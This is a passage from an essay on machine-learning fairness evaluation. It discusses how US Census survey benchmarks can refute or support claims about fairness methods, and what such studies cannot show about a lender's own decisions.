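The census surveys are excellent compared with much of the data used in machine learning. The Census Bureau has decades of experience, documents its questions thoroughly and draws samples that represent the population. People are legally required to answer the American Community Survey, which keeps response rates high. Ding and colleagues provide each of their prediction tasks for 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, or 255 datasets per task, so a researcher can test a claim under many conditions without collecting new data.

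That makes the data particularly suitable for refuting general claims. One large, well-run counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method raises worst-group accuracy wherever it is used, even though the label is only a survey answer. The Massachusetts results refute that claim for both versions of Kim and colleagues' method, provided that the drop in worst-group accuracy is larger than the variation between runs. They claim only an average improvement, however.

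A general claim can also gain support when such tests fail to refute it. In 2021, Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on their datasets for demographic parity or equal error rates, because well-tuned trees already come close to the best possible accuracy. Cruz and Hardt later found no clear exception for equalized odds among 11,000 models on the same five tasks. This is good evidence that the conjecture holds for predictions from American survey data, where errors are unavoidable and the features are few and simple. It is weaker evidence for images or medical scans, where a method can improve the score itself much more.

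The surveys also cover only the United States. Using a wider collection of benchmarks only partly addresses this, since nearly 60% of the 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues collected also come from there.

A careful study on these data can therefore establish how much a method changed particular error rates, for a given cut-off and population, and whether the change was larger than chance would explain. If the study covers enough states and years, it can also establish how much the effect varies among them. It cannot establish which disparity matters most, how the method would perform on a lender's own applicants, or whether using it would make anyone better off. To answer those questions, the lender needs records of its own decisions and their results, and a judgment about which mistakes do the most harm.
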